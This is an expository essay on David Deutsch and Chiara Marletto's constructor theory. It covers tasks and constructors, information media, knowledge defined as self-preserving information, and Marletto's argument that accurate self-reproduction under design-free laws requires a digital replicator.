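# Knowledge and life in constructor theory, and whether its definition of knowledge fits trained AI models

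## What is constructor theory?

Constructor theory is a proposed way of stating the fundamental laws of physics. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computation, set it out in 2012 and has since developed it with Chiara Marletto, also at Oxford. Physicists usually work out what will happen from an initial state and laws of motion. In constructor theory, laws instead state which transformations of physical systems are possible, which are impossible, and why. Deutsch and Marletto use such statements to define information, self-reproduction and knowledge in physical terms. They define knowledge as information that can keep itself physically in existence.

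Marletto (2014), in *Formulating Science in Terms of Possible and Impossible Tasks*, illustrates the change with a comet. Laws of motion give the comet's path from a given starting place and time. A constructor-theoretic account would also describe where the comet can go.

Suppose an inventor builds a perpetual motion machine, a wheel meant to turn forever and drive a mill, and it stops. One explanation is that a certain axle exerts too little torque on the wheel. Another is that any such machine would violate the conservation of energy. Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, accepts both explanations as true, but the second rules out far more, since an inventor who understood only the first would try again with a better axle.

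Physicists already have some laws of the second kind, including conservation of energy. Deutsch argues that the usual wording of this law, that the energy of an isolated system never changes, hides its content. An isolated crystal keeps the arrangement of its atoms as well as its total energy. The two differ only in what something else could do to the crystal. A suitable device could rearrange the atoms and still be able to do the same again, but no device could keep changing the energy of one crystal after another without depleting some outside resource.

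The usual statement of energy conservation also doesn't exclude perpetual motion by itself. It allows one system to supply energy to another for ever, as long as the first system's own energy becomes ever more negative. Physicists exclude this by adding that energy has a lower bound. Deutsch would replace both with the single statement that nothing can change the total energy of the things it transforms and remain just as able to do so again.

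Deutsch thinks a mere list of possible and impossible transformations would be unintelligible without explanations, and so would not count as a theory. Constructor theory treats quantum theory and general relativity as "subsidiary theories", which specify what systems exist and how they behave. It does not replace them, but its principles constrain them as conservation of energy constrains any theory of a particular force.

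### Tasks and constructors

The theory has a small vocabulary. A *substrate* is a physical system that undergoes a transformation. An *attribute* is a property of a substrate, defined as a set of its possible states: a coin has the attribute "heads" in any of the vast number of microscopic states in which it lies at rest with that side up. A *task* is a transformation specified only by its pairs of input and output attributes:

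T = {x₁ → y₁, x₂ → y₂, …, xₙ → yₙ}

Turning over a coin that lies heads up is the task {heads → tails}. Turning over a coin whichever way it lies is the task {heads → tails, tails → heads}, which is more demanding because a single device must handle both inputs. A device for the first task may do anything with a coin that lies tails up. The notation doesn't specify how the input becomes the output or how long the change takes.

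A *constructor* is a system that brings a task about and keeps the ability to bring it about again. The familiar example is a catalyst. Nitrogen and hydrogen combine over iron to make ammonia:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

The two gases are the substrates and the iron is the constructor, because it can still act on the next batch after the reaction. Constructors are a somewhat wider class than catalysts. Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral (2026) point out in *Tests of constructor theory* that a catalyst must return to the same state, while a constructor need only keep the same attribute, so it may change in any way that leaves its ability intact.

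Chemists normally leave the catalyst out of the equation, and Deutsch takes this practice as the model for physics. The atoms must balance, the proportions must be whole numbers and the free energy of the products must not exceed that of the ingredients, whatever the catalyst is. If one counted an iron catalyst as an ingredient and wrote *k* atoms of it on both sides, no particular value of *k* would be right, because the same iron is used repeatedly. The laws of constructor theory therefore mention substrates and tasks but not constructors.

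Deutsch argues that a catalyst causes a reaction, though a chemist might object that it only speeds up one that would happen anyway. By that standard, he answers, nothing causes anything. The parts of a car also assemble themselves through random jostling, but far more slowly than they rust, and in practice cars appear only where there are factories.

A constructor must be able to perform its task again after every run. Suppose a machine's internal battery dies during its hundredth run. The machine can no longer repeat the task, so it was not a constructor before that run either, and by the same reasoning it never was. The same machine without its battery may still be a constructor for a different task, one that lists a charged battery among the substrates. A task has to include everything the process uses up and everything it throws away.

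### What "possible" means

No real device meets the definition of a constructor perfectly. Catalysts degrade and factories turn out faulty goods. Even a machine for turning coins dissipates some energy, is subject to thermal noise and wears out. If a possible task needed a perfect constructor, no task would be possible. Deutsch therefore calls a task *possible* if the laws of physics set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately and reliably a constructor could perform it, and *impossible* if they do.

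In *Constructor theory of time*, Deutsch and Marletto (2026) separate the two requirements, accuracy and reliability. Accuracy is how close the output of a single run comes to the output the task specifies. Reliability is how well the device keeps up that accuracy over repeated use. A coin-turner that turns one coin correctly and then falls apart is accurate but unreliable. If a task is possible, there is an unending sequence of better devices for it. One might fail once in a thousand turns and a later one once in a million, and the failure rate can get arbitrarily close to zero. The devices need not resemble one another. Strictly, "constructor" names an ideal, and Marletto (2014), in *Constructor Theory of Life*, calls the word a placeholder for the infinite sequence of approximations. Iron catalysts, robots and living cells are all approximate constructors.

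This makes "possible" far more permissive than in ordinary speech. Deutsch and Marletto stress that a possible task need never happen. A task is still possible if the only obstacle is a lack of knowledge or money. Every task is either possible or impossible, and the fundamental laws contain no probabilities. Deutsch assumes this rather than deriving it. Proving that a task is possible therefore does not show how often, if ever, anything performs it.

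### Information and the signal lamp

The standard mathematical theory of information, which Claude Shannon published in 1948, deals with sending messages that a receiver can distinguish. In *Constructor Theory of Information*, Deutsch and Marletto (2014) object that it doesn't specify what distinguishing messages consists of physically. To distinguish two messages, the receiver must end up in one of two states, and those states must themselves be distinguishable, so the definition is circular. Deutsch and Marletto start from tasks instead. They define an *information medium* as a substrate with a set S of at least two attributes that meets two conditions.

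The first is permutation. For every way Π of rearranging the members of S, this task must be possible:

{x → Π(x), for every x in S}

The second is copying. For some fixed "blank" attribute x₀ of a second substrate of the same kind, this task must be possible:

{(x, x₀) → (x, x), for every x in S}

Side effects such as waste heat do not matter in either case.

Take a signal lamp with the attributes *on* and *off*. *On* is the set of all states in which the lamp shines, however its atoms are moving. Two attributes have exactly two permutations. One is {on → on, off → off}, which leaves the lamp as it is. The other is {on → off, off → on}, and a push-button that toggles the lamp is a good approximation to a constructor for it. (A lamp with three colours would have six permutations.) Copying needs a second lamp, which starts in the blank attribute *off*:

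{(on, off) → (on, on), (off, off) → (off, off)}

A light sensor wired to the second lamp's switch will repeatedly make the second lamp match the first, leaving the first unchanged. Both conditions hold, so the lamp is an information medium. Its capacity is the logarithm of the number of attributes in the set, or log₂ 2 = 1 bit for two attributes.

Two such lamps together have four combined attributes and hold two bits. Deutsch and Marletto treat this as an example of a conjectured law of physics, the *interoperability principle*, that any two information media together form another. For this to be true, nature must contain interactions that can copy information from any kind of medium to any other, such as from a lamp to a nerve cell or to ink on paper.

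Either condition can fail while the other holds. Freiberger (2020) illustrates this in *Understanding information* with a pedestrian traffic light. If the light sticks at red, the switching fails. If someone puts a bag over it, it still switches, but nothing copies its colour into a pedestrian's brain. A stricter example comes from quantum theory, in which no measurement can reliably tell certain pairs of states apart. Swapping the two states in such a pair may be a possible task, but quantum theory rules out any device that copies both, so the pair fails the test.

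The permutation condition has the odd consequence that two physically identical signals can differ in whether they carry information. *Information is a Counterfactual Property* illustrates this with two friends lost at night in a foggy field. One crosses the field to look for a road, and they agree that at 11pm he or she will switch on a strong lamp only if the road is there. The lamp shines, and the waiting friend follows. Now suppose the lamp had jammed on before they parted. At 11pm the electromagnetic field between the friends is exactly the same as before, but the waiting friend learns nothing, because the lamp would have been shining whether or not there was a road.

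Whether the light carries a message therefore depends on whether the lamp could have been off. Philosophers call such a property *counterfactual*. Under Deutsch and Marletto's definition, a substrate holds information if it has one of the attributes in the set and could have been given any of the others. An initial state and laws of motion yield a full description of the light, but that description is the same whether or not the lamp could have been off.

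Shannon's theory also covers the jammed lamp, because the signal "on" then has a probability of one and so conveys zero bits. The two theories agree on this example, but Shannon had to assume probabilities and distinguishable messages, and Deutsch and Marletto use neither. *The use of counterfactuals in physics*, a follow-up to the essay, concedes a more awkward difficulty, which is that the lamp is stuck only as a premise of the story and not because of any law of physics. Someone could put it out with a hammer, so turning it off is still possible in the strict sense. The story shows the form of the definition, but to apply the definition strictly one has to state exactly what the substrate includes and what a constructor may use.

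### Programmable constructors

A *programmable constructor* takes its task from information supplied to it, unlike a push-button, which can only toggle its lamp. Deutsch's example is the ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins inside cells. Its substrates are amino acids and ATP, the cell's fuel, and its outputs are a protein, spent fuel and waste. A strand of RNA specifies, in code, which protein the ribosome makes. The RNA is still there at the end of the process, so it counts as part of the constructor rather than as a substrate. The rest of the constructor, which is the ribosome with its helper enzymes and water, is the programmable constructor.

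The *repertoire* of a programmable constructor is the set of tasks it can perform, given the right program. A *universal constructor* would be one whose repertoire includes that of every other programmable constructor. Nobody knows whether the laws of physics allow one, though Deutsch conjectures that a proof exists. A universal constructor could do much more than a universal computer. In the Quanta Magazine interview *How to Rewrite the Laws of Physics in the Language of Impossibility* (2021), Marletto remarks that her Mac cannot make another Mac out of raw materials. Deutsch guesses that humans are not universal constructors either, because they may not want to follow arbitrary instructions indefinitely and nobody can program them to do so.

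### From von Neumann to the present group

The word "constructor" comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who wondered in the 1940s how organisms could reproduce themselves faithfully. Before anyone knew the structure of DNA, he concluded that an organism must be a programmable constructor that both copies its program and executes it. He tried and failed to work this out in terms of atoms and their interactions. He then simplified the laws of physics until he had a working model, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. This founded the study of cellular automata, but the model was no longer connected to real physics.

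Deutsch came to constructor theory from computing. In *It's a Much Bigger Thing Than It Looks*, Deutsch (2000) spoke of a "quantum constructor theory", a theory of what can be built. Physicists were then arguing over whether anyone could build a useful quantum computer out of atoms, and he observed that no scientific theory existed to settle such questions. For a time he had thought that the quantum theory of computation was the whole of physics, because a universal quantum computer can simulate any finite physical object. In *Constructor Theory*, an Edge interview, Deutsch (2012) says he later found that the quantum theory of computation does not specify which program corresponds to which object. He first planned to extend the theory to do this, but gave up the plan because the result would still have had the old pattern of initial state, laws of motion and final state.

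Deutsch released the founding paper, *Constructor theory* (2013), as a preprint in October 2012, and the journal *Synthese* published it in December 2013. Marletto became interested in the theory in 2011, as a doctoral student, and has worked on it full time since 2013. The Royal Society published Deutsch and Marletto's joint theory of information in 2015. Marletto's theory of life came out at about the same time, and she went on to lead the work on probability and thermodynamics. She and the physicist Vlatko Vedral have also proposed experiments to test whether gravity has quantum features.

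The group working on constructor theory remains small. The *About Us* page on the Constructor Theory website places the research at Oxford's physics department and Wolfson College, with collaborators in Turin and Singapore, and lists several private foundations as funders. When Freiberger asked in 2020 whether physicists around the world were using the theory to recast their laws, the answer was "Not quite yet". In the 2026 review by Marletto and colleagues, almost every paper cited on constructor theory itself has Deutsch or Marletto as an author. The review describes the theory of knowledge as still under development, and its reference for that theory is Deutsch's *The Universal Constructor*, which is still in preparation.

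## How does constructor theory define knowledge?

Constructor theory defines knowledge as self-preserving information. Until Deutsch finishes *The Universal Constructor*, this definition appears only in a few differently worded sentences in books and papers. His founding paper introduces it with an old puzzle about a ship.

### The ship of Theseus

According to legend, the Athenians kept the ship in which Theseus had sailed to Crete as a monument, replacing each plank as it rotted until none of the originals remained. Philosophers have long debated whether it was still the same ship, which Deutsch thinks is mostly a question about the meaning of "same". He is more interested in what kept the ship in shape.

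Athens repeatedly performs the task of restoring the ship to its original state, so the ship is a substrate and Athens looks like the constructor. But without a blueprint, small errors would add up over many repairs and change the ship's shape. Athens must therefore be a programmable constructor, with the blueprint as part of its program. The scroll that holds the blueprint is another substrate, because it also decays and the Athenians have to maintain it. The program must also include the ideas that make each generation want to continue the repairs. The people who hold those ideas die and others replace them, which makes the Athenians substrates too.

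A constructor has to keep its ability to perform its task, and only the information lasts long enough for that, not any plank, scroll or citizen. Deutsch concludes that this information "meets the definition of a constructor more closely than anything else". He calls it an *abstract constructor*, meaning information that meets the definition even though the objects holding it are replaced.

For readers who doubt that an abstraction can move a plank, Deutsch suggests weakening the definition of a constructor from "can cause" to "can cause, or codes for". He is firmer in Eliason's extracts from his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he holds that abstract entities are real and help to cause physical events. The firmer answer suits the definition of knowledge better, because a blueprint can code for a ship that nobody ever builds, and information that merely coded for its own survival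 would likewise not survive just by doing so.

Abstract constructors also complicate the rule that the laws of constructor theory refer to substrates and tasks but not to constructors. Deutsch thinks some of these laws, such as the interoperability principle, refer directly to abstract constructors. If he is right, physics cannot omit this kind of constructor.

Information needs very little to qualify as an abstract constructor. Marletto shows this with a copying device, the simplest programmable constructor. When the signal lamp is on, for example, the lamp and the light sensor that copies its state form a constructor for turning other lamps on, with the attribute *on* as its program. Any information that a device can copy or execute has causal power in this sense.

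Deutsch describes knowledge as the most important kind of abstract constructor. In the ship example, the details of the ship's shape are fairly arbitrary, since the Athenians could have preserved a different shape just as well. But their ideas must also have included a way of getting the next generation to hold those same ideas and reject rival ones, and Deutsch counts this second part as knowledge.

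### One definition in several wordings

The founding paper defines knowledge as information that, once physically embodied in a suitable environment, "tends to cause itself to remain so". Deutsch adds that it survives criticism, testing, random noise and error-correction. He had used almost the same words a year earlier in *The Beginning of Infinity*, adding that such information is very unlikely to arise except through evolution or thought. That remark is about where knowledge comes from and isn't part of the definition, so information that arose by a fluke and then kept itself in existence would still qualify.

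Marletto explicitly calls knowledge a constructor. She describes it as information that "can act as a constructor" and can "cause itself to remain instantiated in physical substrates". Her wording replaces "tends to" with "can", which suits a theory whose laws contain no probabilities. It also omits the requirement of a suitable environment. Taken literally, it would therefore count almost any string of letters as knowledge, because the string could keep itself in existence somewhere, for instance among people who revered it. However, her sentence comes from a discussion of the recipe inside a factory or a cell, where the context already supplies the environment.

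Marletto's popular book *The Science of Can and Can't* (2021) approaches knowledge through genes. In a passage quoted in The Marginalian's *A General Theory of Possibility* (2021), she asks what distinguishes helpful changes in a genetic recipe from unhelpful ones. Her answer is "resilient information", meaning information that can keep itself instantiated in physical systems. The phrase omits the word "constructor" and suggests a matter of degree, and she goes on to call knowledge the most resilient stuff that can exist. She also says that genes last by "encoding some facts about the environment", whereas the shorter definitions do not require knowledge to be about anything.

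Marletto and colleagues define knowledge in more than one way in their 2026 review. In a proposal for experiments, they first define it as information that can act as a constructor. This definition leaves out self-preservation and would include any working program. A few sentences later, they define it more fully as information that can cause or prevent transformations, "including maintaining its own persistence", under laws of physics not specifically designed to preserve it. The word "prevent" allows for information that lasts by stopping a change, such as corrosion, instead of by making new copies. The clause about laws excludes a pattern that lasts only because the laws of physics happen to protect it.

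Molnar restates the definition in *The Replicator Theory of Knowledge* (2021), a master's thesis in philosophy at Central European University, and credits it to *The Beginning of Infinity*. In Molnar's version, knowledge is information that tends to stay in existence once a suitable physical system embodies it, and that helps cause its own copying, "while most variants of it do not". Molnar makes the further requirements about copying and variants explicit.

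The copying requirement is narrower than Deutsch intended. In *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch (1997) imagines an artificial species whose genes are patterns etched in diamond. These genes cannot replicate, but they make the organism protect the diamond from corrosion, from rivals that would etch something else into it, and from thieves who would cut it into a gemstone. Deutsch argues that they would embody knowledge just as real genes do. His more ordinary example is a sound recording that someone transfers from vinyl to tape and later to compact disc. The constructor-theoretic wordings are consistent with his view, since all those that mention self-preservation require only that the information continue to exist.

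### What the idea owes to Popper and Dawkins

The idea that knowledge does not need a knower comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Three Worlds*, Popper (1978) proposed that the universe contains at least three interacting sub-universes. *Popper's epistemology and world three* (Irzik, 1995) describes world one as containing physical objects and processes, world two as containing mental states and dispositions to behave, and world three as containing the contents of thought. Subjective knowledge is a state of mind or a disposition, so it belongs to world two. Objective knowledge consists of "problems, theories, and arguments as such" and belongs to world three. A theory in a closed book is still objective knowledge, even if nobody is thinking about it.

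Deutsch says he is adopting Popper's conception of knowledge, but he changes it. Popper counts problems and arguments as objective knowledge whether or not they last, while Deutsch counts only information that tends to keep itself in existence. His first example is DNA. Marletto also holds that information and knowledge are part of the physical world. In a passage that The Marginalian quotes, she argues that the laws of physics determine whether a system has the counterfactual properties that let it carry information.

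The biologist Richard Dawkins gave an account of how information could preserve itself. He described evolution in terms of replicators, the things that get copied from one generation to the next, and treated organisms as their vehicles. He also coined the word "meme" for ideas that spread by copying, such as a joke that makes people retell it. Dawkins called anything that gets copied a replicator, whatever the reason for the copying. *The Fabric of Reality* uses the word only for things that help to cause their own copying, which Dawkins called *active* replicators.

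To decide whether something helps cause its own copying, Deutsch imagines replacing it with almost any other object, even a rather similar one. If the copying would then stop, the original's specific form helped cause it. Working genes pass this test. Cells also copy *junk DNA*, the stretches of an organism's DNA that are not genes and have no known use, but it fails the test because cells would copy almost any other sequence of similar length just as well.

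### Genes across universes

The comparison with junk DNA makes it hard to treat knowledge as a physical property. Suppose one of a bear's genes contains the sequence TCGTCGTTTC, and the same sequence occurs by chance in its junk DNA. The two segments are physically identical, but the one in the gene embodies a small amount of knowledge and the other embodies none. The lamp in the fog raised a similar problem for information.

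In 1997, fifteen years before constructor theory, Deutsch answered with the many-universes interpretation of quantum theory. On this view, our universe is one of a vast number in which chance events turn out differently. When a cosmic ray hits a strand of DNA, its counterparts in other universes hit the strand at other points or miss it, so one event produces a range of mutations. Most mutations in the gene segment would prevent the bear's genes from getting copied, so living bears in almost all nearby universes have TCGTCGTTTC at that place. Most mutations in the junk segment have no effect on copying, so they build up over the generations and the segment comes to differ widely between universes.

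Deutsch has to specify which segments to compare, since some universes contain no bears or even no DNA. He considers only universes in which a machine analyses a sample of bear DNA and prints the ten letters at a set position relative to certain landmarks. The gene has a regular structure across these universes, "like a crystal in the multiverse". A better-adapted gene stays the same over a wider range of universes.

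Deutsch looks for knowledge in structures that seem irregular within any one universe but are the same in many. He requires the irregularity because the laws of physics alone can make things alike across universes, as when they make most stars nearly spherical. The anatomy of a living bear meets both conditions, but the pattern of the constellation called the Great Bear differs in nearby universes because it grew out of small random differences in a cloud of gas.

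Deutsch stresses that nobody can look into other universes, and he concedes in *The Beginning of Infinity* that most physicists do not accept the many-universes interpretation. The comparison also seems to depend partly on a sequence's history. A stretch of junk DNA that had little time to mutate would look the same in many nearby universes, even though it contains no knowledge.

The definition does not need other universes, and the wordings from 2012 onwards do not mention them. Deutsch describes how biologists could in principle find the genes in a single universe. They would make many variants of the bear's DNA, raise bears from each variant in a range of typical environments, and see which bears had offspring. The two identical segments then differ in what would happen to their variants, which is a counterfactual property.

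### Five conditions and one gene

Taken together, the wordings contain five conditions:

1. It is information.
2. It has causal power.
3. What it causes includes its own continued existence in some physical form.
4. This holds relative to an environment.
5. Most variants of it would not do the same in that environment.

*The Fabric of Reality* uses the gene for insulin, the hormone that controls blood sugar, as a main example, and the same gene can be used to test all five.

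A gene is a sequence of bases. Each position holds one of four bases and could have held any of the others, and cells copy the sequence whenever they divide. The gene therefore meets the permutation and copying requirements for information. The information can also exist apart from the DNA that usually holds it. Molnar notes that many gene variants are now stored in computer memory, and that a laboratory could rebuild one from that record even after it had died out in its original species.

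The gene has causal power because certain cells in the pancreas use it to make insulin. It remains afterwards and can direct the production of more. Like the RNA in a ribosome, it is the program of a programmable constructor.

The third condition involves a much longer chain of causes. Insulin helps keep an animal alive until it has offspring, and the offspring inherit copies of the gene, so its sequence outlasts the individual molecules. *The Fabric of Reality* describes the gene's contribution as one small step in an enormously complicated process, the whole life cycle of the organism. A gene can therefore "cause itself to remain" without doing so alone, as long as it makes a difference to whether the copying happens.

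Whether a gene's sequence counts as knowledge depends on its environment. Deutsch defines a replicator's *niche* as the set of all possible environments in which it would cause itself to be copied. A bear's insulin gene depends on the bear's other genes and on those of the plants and animals the bear eats. Its niche also includes laboratories where biologists put the gene into bacteria. In a dish of sterile water, the same gene would do nothing to preserve its sequence. The short definitions of knowledge don't specify what makes an environment "suitable".

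Deutsch argues that the insulin gene meets the fifth condition because the overwhelming majority of its variants would not produce a chemical that could do insulin's job. An animal with such a variant in place of the gene would die without offspring unless something else kept it alive. His claim about the majority depends on which variants one counts, and it is safer for large changes to the gene than for small ones. Many single-letter changes leave the resulting protein the same, and doctors treated people for decades with pig insulin, which differs from human insulin in one amino acid.

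Deutsch deals with this by treating adaptation as a matter of degree. The more sensitive the copying is to a gene's exact form, the better adapted the gene is. In a passage that Eliason quotes, Deutsch says more cautiously that few if any small changes would improve a well-adapted gene, some would make no practical difference, and most of the others would make it worse. He calls both such genes and good explanations "hard to vary". Molnar likewise describes a continuum, from information that does not replicate at all to full replicators.

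The fifth condition is a large part of why junk DNA does not count as knowledge. A junk sequence is information in the constructor-theoretic sense, and it can last for many generations. It even contributes a little to its own copying, because cells can copy DNA but not other molecules. But it fails the fifth condition because almost any other sequence would have lasted equally well.

### Why the definition leaves out belief, truth and justification

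Philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. Constructor theory's definition does not mention justification, truth, belief or a knower.

Molnar sees this as a way past a long-standing problem. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier described people whose beliefs are true and justified but do not seem to amount to knowledge. A familiar case is someone who reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Linda Zagzebski later gave a general recipe for such cases, which starts with a justified but false belief and changes the story so that the belief turns out true by luck. The recipe works against any account on which a justified belief can be false, but not against constructor theory's definition, which mentions neither justification nor belief. The definition avoids Gettier's problem without solving it, because it does not settle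 whether the person looking at the clock knows the time.

Deutsch's objection to justification comes from Popper. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, though one black swan can refute it. Popper concluded that science advances by guessing theories and eliminating the bad ones, and that nothing establishes a theory as true or even probable. In Eliason's extracts, Deutsch argues that the demand for justification turns "how do we know?" into "by what authority do we claim?". He holds that no such authority exists and that even the best explanations probably contain mistakes.

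If that is right, a definition that required complete truth would exclude most of science. Molnar gives the example of Newton's mechanics, which wrongly predicts certain movements of the planets. Einstein's general relativity has replaced it, but engineers have achieved a great deal with it. Molnar follows Popper in holding that theories can be true to different degrees.

A definition of knowledge that covers genes cannot require belief or a knower. DNA does not believe anything, and Molnar remarks that one would otherwise have to credit retroviruses with beliefs in their RNA. Deutsch wants to include genes because he thinks knowledge belongs in fundamental physics. In *The Fabric of Reality*, he uses the future of the Sun to answer the objection that knowledge matters to humans only as eucalyptus matters to koalas. According to the theory of stellar evolution, the Sun will swell into a red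 giant in about five billion years and engulf the Earth. No known law of physics forbids our descendants from preventing this by removing matter from the Sun. The colour of the Sun ten billion years from now therefore depends on what knowledge exists by then and how people use it.

Deutsch later extended the argument to almost every physically possible transformation, since most would happen only if someone created and applied the knowledge to bring them about. If knowledge has effects on this scale, physicists need a definition that does not depend on human psychology.

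Accuracy can still help information survive. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch describes how students learn a theory in physics by guessing at what it means, finding faults in their guesses and trying again. A good theory is so hard to vary that the students end up with the same theory as its originator, even if none of them cares about copying it faithfully.

Other ideas last for reasons that have little to do with their subject. Molnar accepts that the definition covers jokes, songs, and long-lived ideas that most people now consider wrong, such as misogyny. Such ideas spread because of some regularity in their surroundings, often a fact about human psychology. A rule of thumb that rhymes may outlast a more accurate one because rhymes are easier to remember. The Norse story that the stars were sparks fixed to the inside of a dead frost giant's skull lasted for generations. Molnar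 suggests that it embodies more knowledge about what mattered to a warrior people in a cold climate than about astronomy.

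## How does constructor theory explain life without design in the laws of physics?

Marletto's definition of knowledge is one step in an argument about living things. Even a bacterium has many different parts that work together, and it repeats complicated processes very accurately, as if someone had designed it. Biologists explain this appearance of design by natural selection among genes, which organisms copy from one generation to the next with occasional errors. The explanation assumes that the laws of physics allow such accurate copying. Marletto asks whether laws that contain no design for living things would allow it. If they would not, the theory of evolution would only have moved the design from organisms into the laws of physics.

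She argues that, given enough time, energy and raw material, the laws need only allow digital information to exist. She also argues that under such laws anything that reproduces itself accurately must contain a copyable recipe, as bacteria do in their DNA.

Marletto uses the word "life" differently in the preprint and journal versions of her paper. In a footnote to the preprint, she calls it shorthand for the processes that evolution relies on and declines to define it further. In the journal version, she uses it for anything with the appearance of design. Taken literally, the second usage would include cars and robots, which she says also have this appearance and owe it indirectly to natural selection. Her argument works with either usage because it is about accurate self-reproduction.

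### Wigner's objection

The physicist Eugene Wigner argued in 1961 that quantum theory makes self-reproduction all but impossible. He imagined a system that starts as one organism in a supply of nutrients and ends as two organisms and some leftovers. In quantum theory, a reversible rule called a *unitary* transformation turns each initial state of the whole system into a final state. Nobody could work out this transformation for anything as complicated as an organism, so Wigner assumed that it was random and compared the number of equations with the number of unknowns.

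If the organism's state takes *d* numbers to describe and the leftovers' state takes *r*, the final state of two organisms and the leftovers has d × d × r components. Each component gives an equation that must hold. The unknowns are the organism's state (*d* numbers), the nutrients' initial state (d × r) and the leftovers' final state (*r*). If *d* and *r* are both 1,000, there are a billion equations and only about a million unknowns. The gap is far wider for a real organism. *Schrodinger's cat versus Darwin* (2009) cites Wigner's conclusion that "it would be a miracle" if all the equations held, though he also called his argument "not truly conclusive".

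An organism stays the same organism through many small changes of state, so a more realistic version of the argument requires that a whole set of states reproduce. In Marletto's reconstruction, the fraction of transformations that achieve this shrinks towards zero as the organism becomes more specialised, that is, as its set of states becomes a smaller part of all the states the same matter could be in.

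Wigner concluded that accurate self-reproduction was infinitely unlikely unless the transformation was "tailored" to permit it, and he proposed that physics needed extra "biotonic" laws for living things. The mathematician Jacob Bronowski thought this no different in principle from Lord Bolingbroke's eighteenth-century argument for a creator, which held that an organism is at least as complicated as a clock and that clocks do not come into being by accident. Bolingbroke had credited God with the extra coordination that Wigner attributed to biotonic laws.

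### Laws without design

Marletto uses the term *no-design laws* for laws of physics that do not already contain the design of biological adaptations. She defines them in terms of *generic resources*, which are substrates that exist in effectively unlimited numbers. On the early Earth these included photons, water, simple catalysts and small organic molecules. No-design laws meet two conditions:

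- Generic resources can perform only a few tasks, and only to a limited accuracy. These *elementary tasks* are physically simple and contain no design of adaptations.
- Generic resources acting only on generic resources can never produce a good approximation to a constructor for any other task.

A molecule that snaps into place on a catalyst, even if it arrives slightly out of position, performs an elementary task.

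Marletto also gives examples of laws that would break these conditions. Under such laws, accurate constructors such as bacteria might be among the generic resources. The forces of nature might copy the arrangement of a bacterium's atoms onto raw material, or a bacterium might form spontaneously and directly from such material. Or the laws might permit only mutations that improve an organism in its environment.

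Read literally, Marletto's condition that generic resources can never produce a good constructor would rule out the origin of life, because the early Earth had only generic resources. She later argues that natural selection could lead from generic resources to accurate self-reproducers, so she must mean only that generic resources can't produce a good constructor directly, in a sudden jump, though she doesn't state this limit in the condition.

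Wigner's approach counts laws as free of design if they are typical of all possible laws. Marletto objects that typicality depends on an arbitrary choice of how to weight the possibilities. The actual laws may well be untypical, for instance because objects interact only with their immediate surroundings, but that does not mean they contain the design of a bacterium. She responds similarly to the apparent fine-tuning of the constants of nature. Slightly different constants might have made life impossible, but they would also have ruled out many things that have nothing to do with life.

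The argument applies to our universe only if our laws of physics meet its conditions. Marletto says in an endnote that quantum theory meets them because the universe began in a uniform state and the elementary interactions contain no adaptations.

### Why an accurate constructor needs a recipe

Marletto begins with a car factory. Let *T* be the task of making cars from generic resources, and let *F* be anything that performs *T* with high accuracy. *F* is a factory in a broad sense, including every process that turns raw materials such as iron ore into parts.

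Under no-design laws, neither the forces of nature nor the generic resources can perform *T* accurately, so *F* must perform it through a series of smaller tasks. Marletto calls this procedure a *recipe*.

The smaller tasks cannot be specific to cars. If a machine in the factory could do its part only because the car's design was already built into it, that machine would need as much explaining as the factory. *F* must therefore have two parts, *V* and *P*. *V* performs general subtasks that could also be used to make other things. *P* contains the recipe and controls which subtasks *V* performs, and when. In constructor theory, *V* is called a programmable constructor and *P* is its program, a set of instructions (p₁, p₂, …, pₙ).

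The same reasoning applies to each subtask that is not elementary. A robot that builds doors contains smaller robots that perform the simpler tasks of building handles and windows. The division ends at elementary tasks, which happen without instructions. For example, the factory can oxidise an aluminium coating just by leaving it exposed to air.

Under no-design laws every constructor wears out, so the recipe cannot be a permanent part of the factory. Something has to make a new *V* and a new *P* before the old ones fail. The factory can build a new *V* from generic resources by following instructions. If it needed another recipe to make *P*, that recipe would need its own, and so on without end. The laws of physics cannot supply *P* either. Marletto concludes that the only way left is to copy the existing *P* one unit at a time, without regard to what it is for. The recipe must therefore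 be in a *modular replicator*, an object made of units that a device can copy one by one.

Finally, the factory makes mistakes and has to correct them. To check a door's position, it needs a standard to compare it with, so the recipe must contain information about the task. This information controls the factory and outlasts each object that holds it, so it meets Marletto's definition of knowledge.

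The factory also has to correct errors in copying the recipe. Marletto argues that this requires digital units, whose allowed values are separated by values that are not allowed. Suppose the recipe consisted of metal rods, and the length of each rod was an instruction. If every length were allowed, a copy of a 10-centimetre rod that came out at 10.01 centimetres would be a valid instruction. A device could not detect the error from the copy alone, and small errors would add up from copy to copy. If only whole centimetres were allowed, the device could recognise 10.01 as an error and trim the rod back to 10.

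### How a cell reproduces itself

A self-reproducer is a constructor that makes another instance of itself from raw materials that contain neither a copy of it nor anything else that could make one. It must rely only on itself and the laws of physics, whereas a replicator may rely on an outside copier, as a computer virus relies on a factory-made computer.

Pati and Braunstein (2008), in *Quantum Mechanical Universal Constructor*, describe the difficulty von Neumann faced in designing a self-reproducer. A machine that builds whatever its instructions describe can build a second machine like itself, but the second machine has no instructions. Adding a description of the instructions to the instructions makes them longer, and the longer version needs a description too. Von Neumann avoided this by having one device execute the instructions and another merely copy them. A control unit then puts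 the copy into the new machine.

Marletto applies the factory argument to this design and borrows the terms *replicator* and *vehicle* from Dawkins. The replicator *R* holds the recipe for the whole self-reproducer. The vehicle *V* is the rest of it, and contains a copier *C* and a builder *B*. If *N* stands for generic resources and *W* for waste, reproduction has two phases:

Copy phase, performed by *C*: (R, N) → (R, R, W)

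Construction phase, performed by *B* following *R*: N → (V, W)

The new replicator and the new vehicle together make up the offspring.

In a bacterium, the replicator is the DNA. Its units are nucleotides, each carrying one base. The copier consists of the enzymes that replicate DNA, and it works on any sequence, so it also passes on mutations. The builder includes the ribosomes, whose RNA programs are transcripts of the DNA. The copier copies the DNA one nucleotide at a time, but the ribosomes translate the transcripts three nucleotides at a time. Each group of three is a *codon*, and most codons specify an amino acid.

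Marletto adds that the replicator's units must themselves be generic resources, because otherwise the cell would need a further recipe to make them. She considers nucleotides simple enough to have occurred naturally before life existed.

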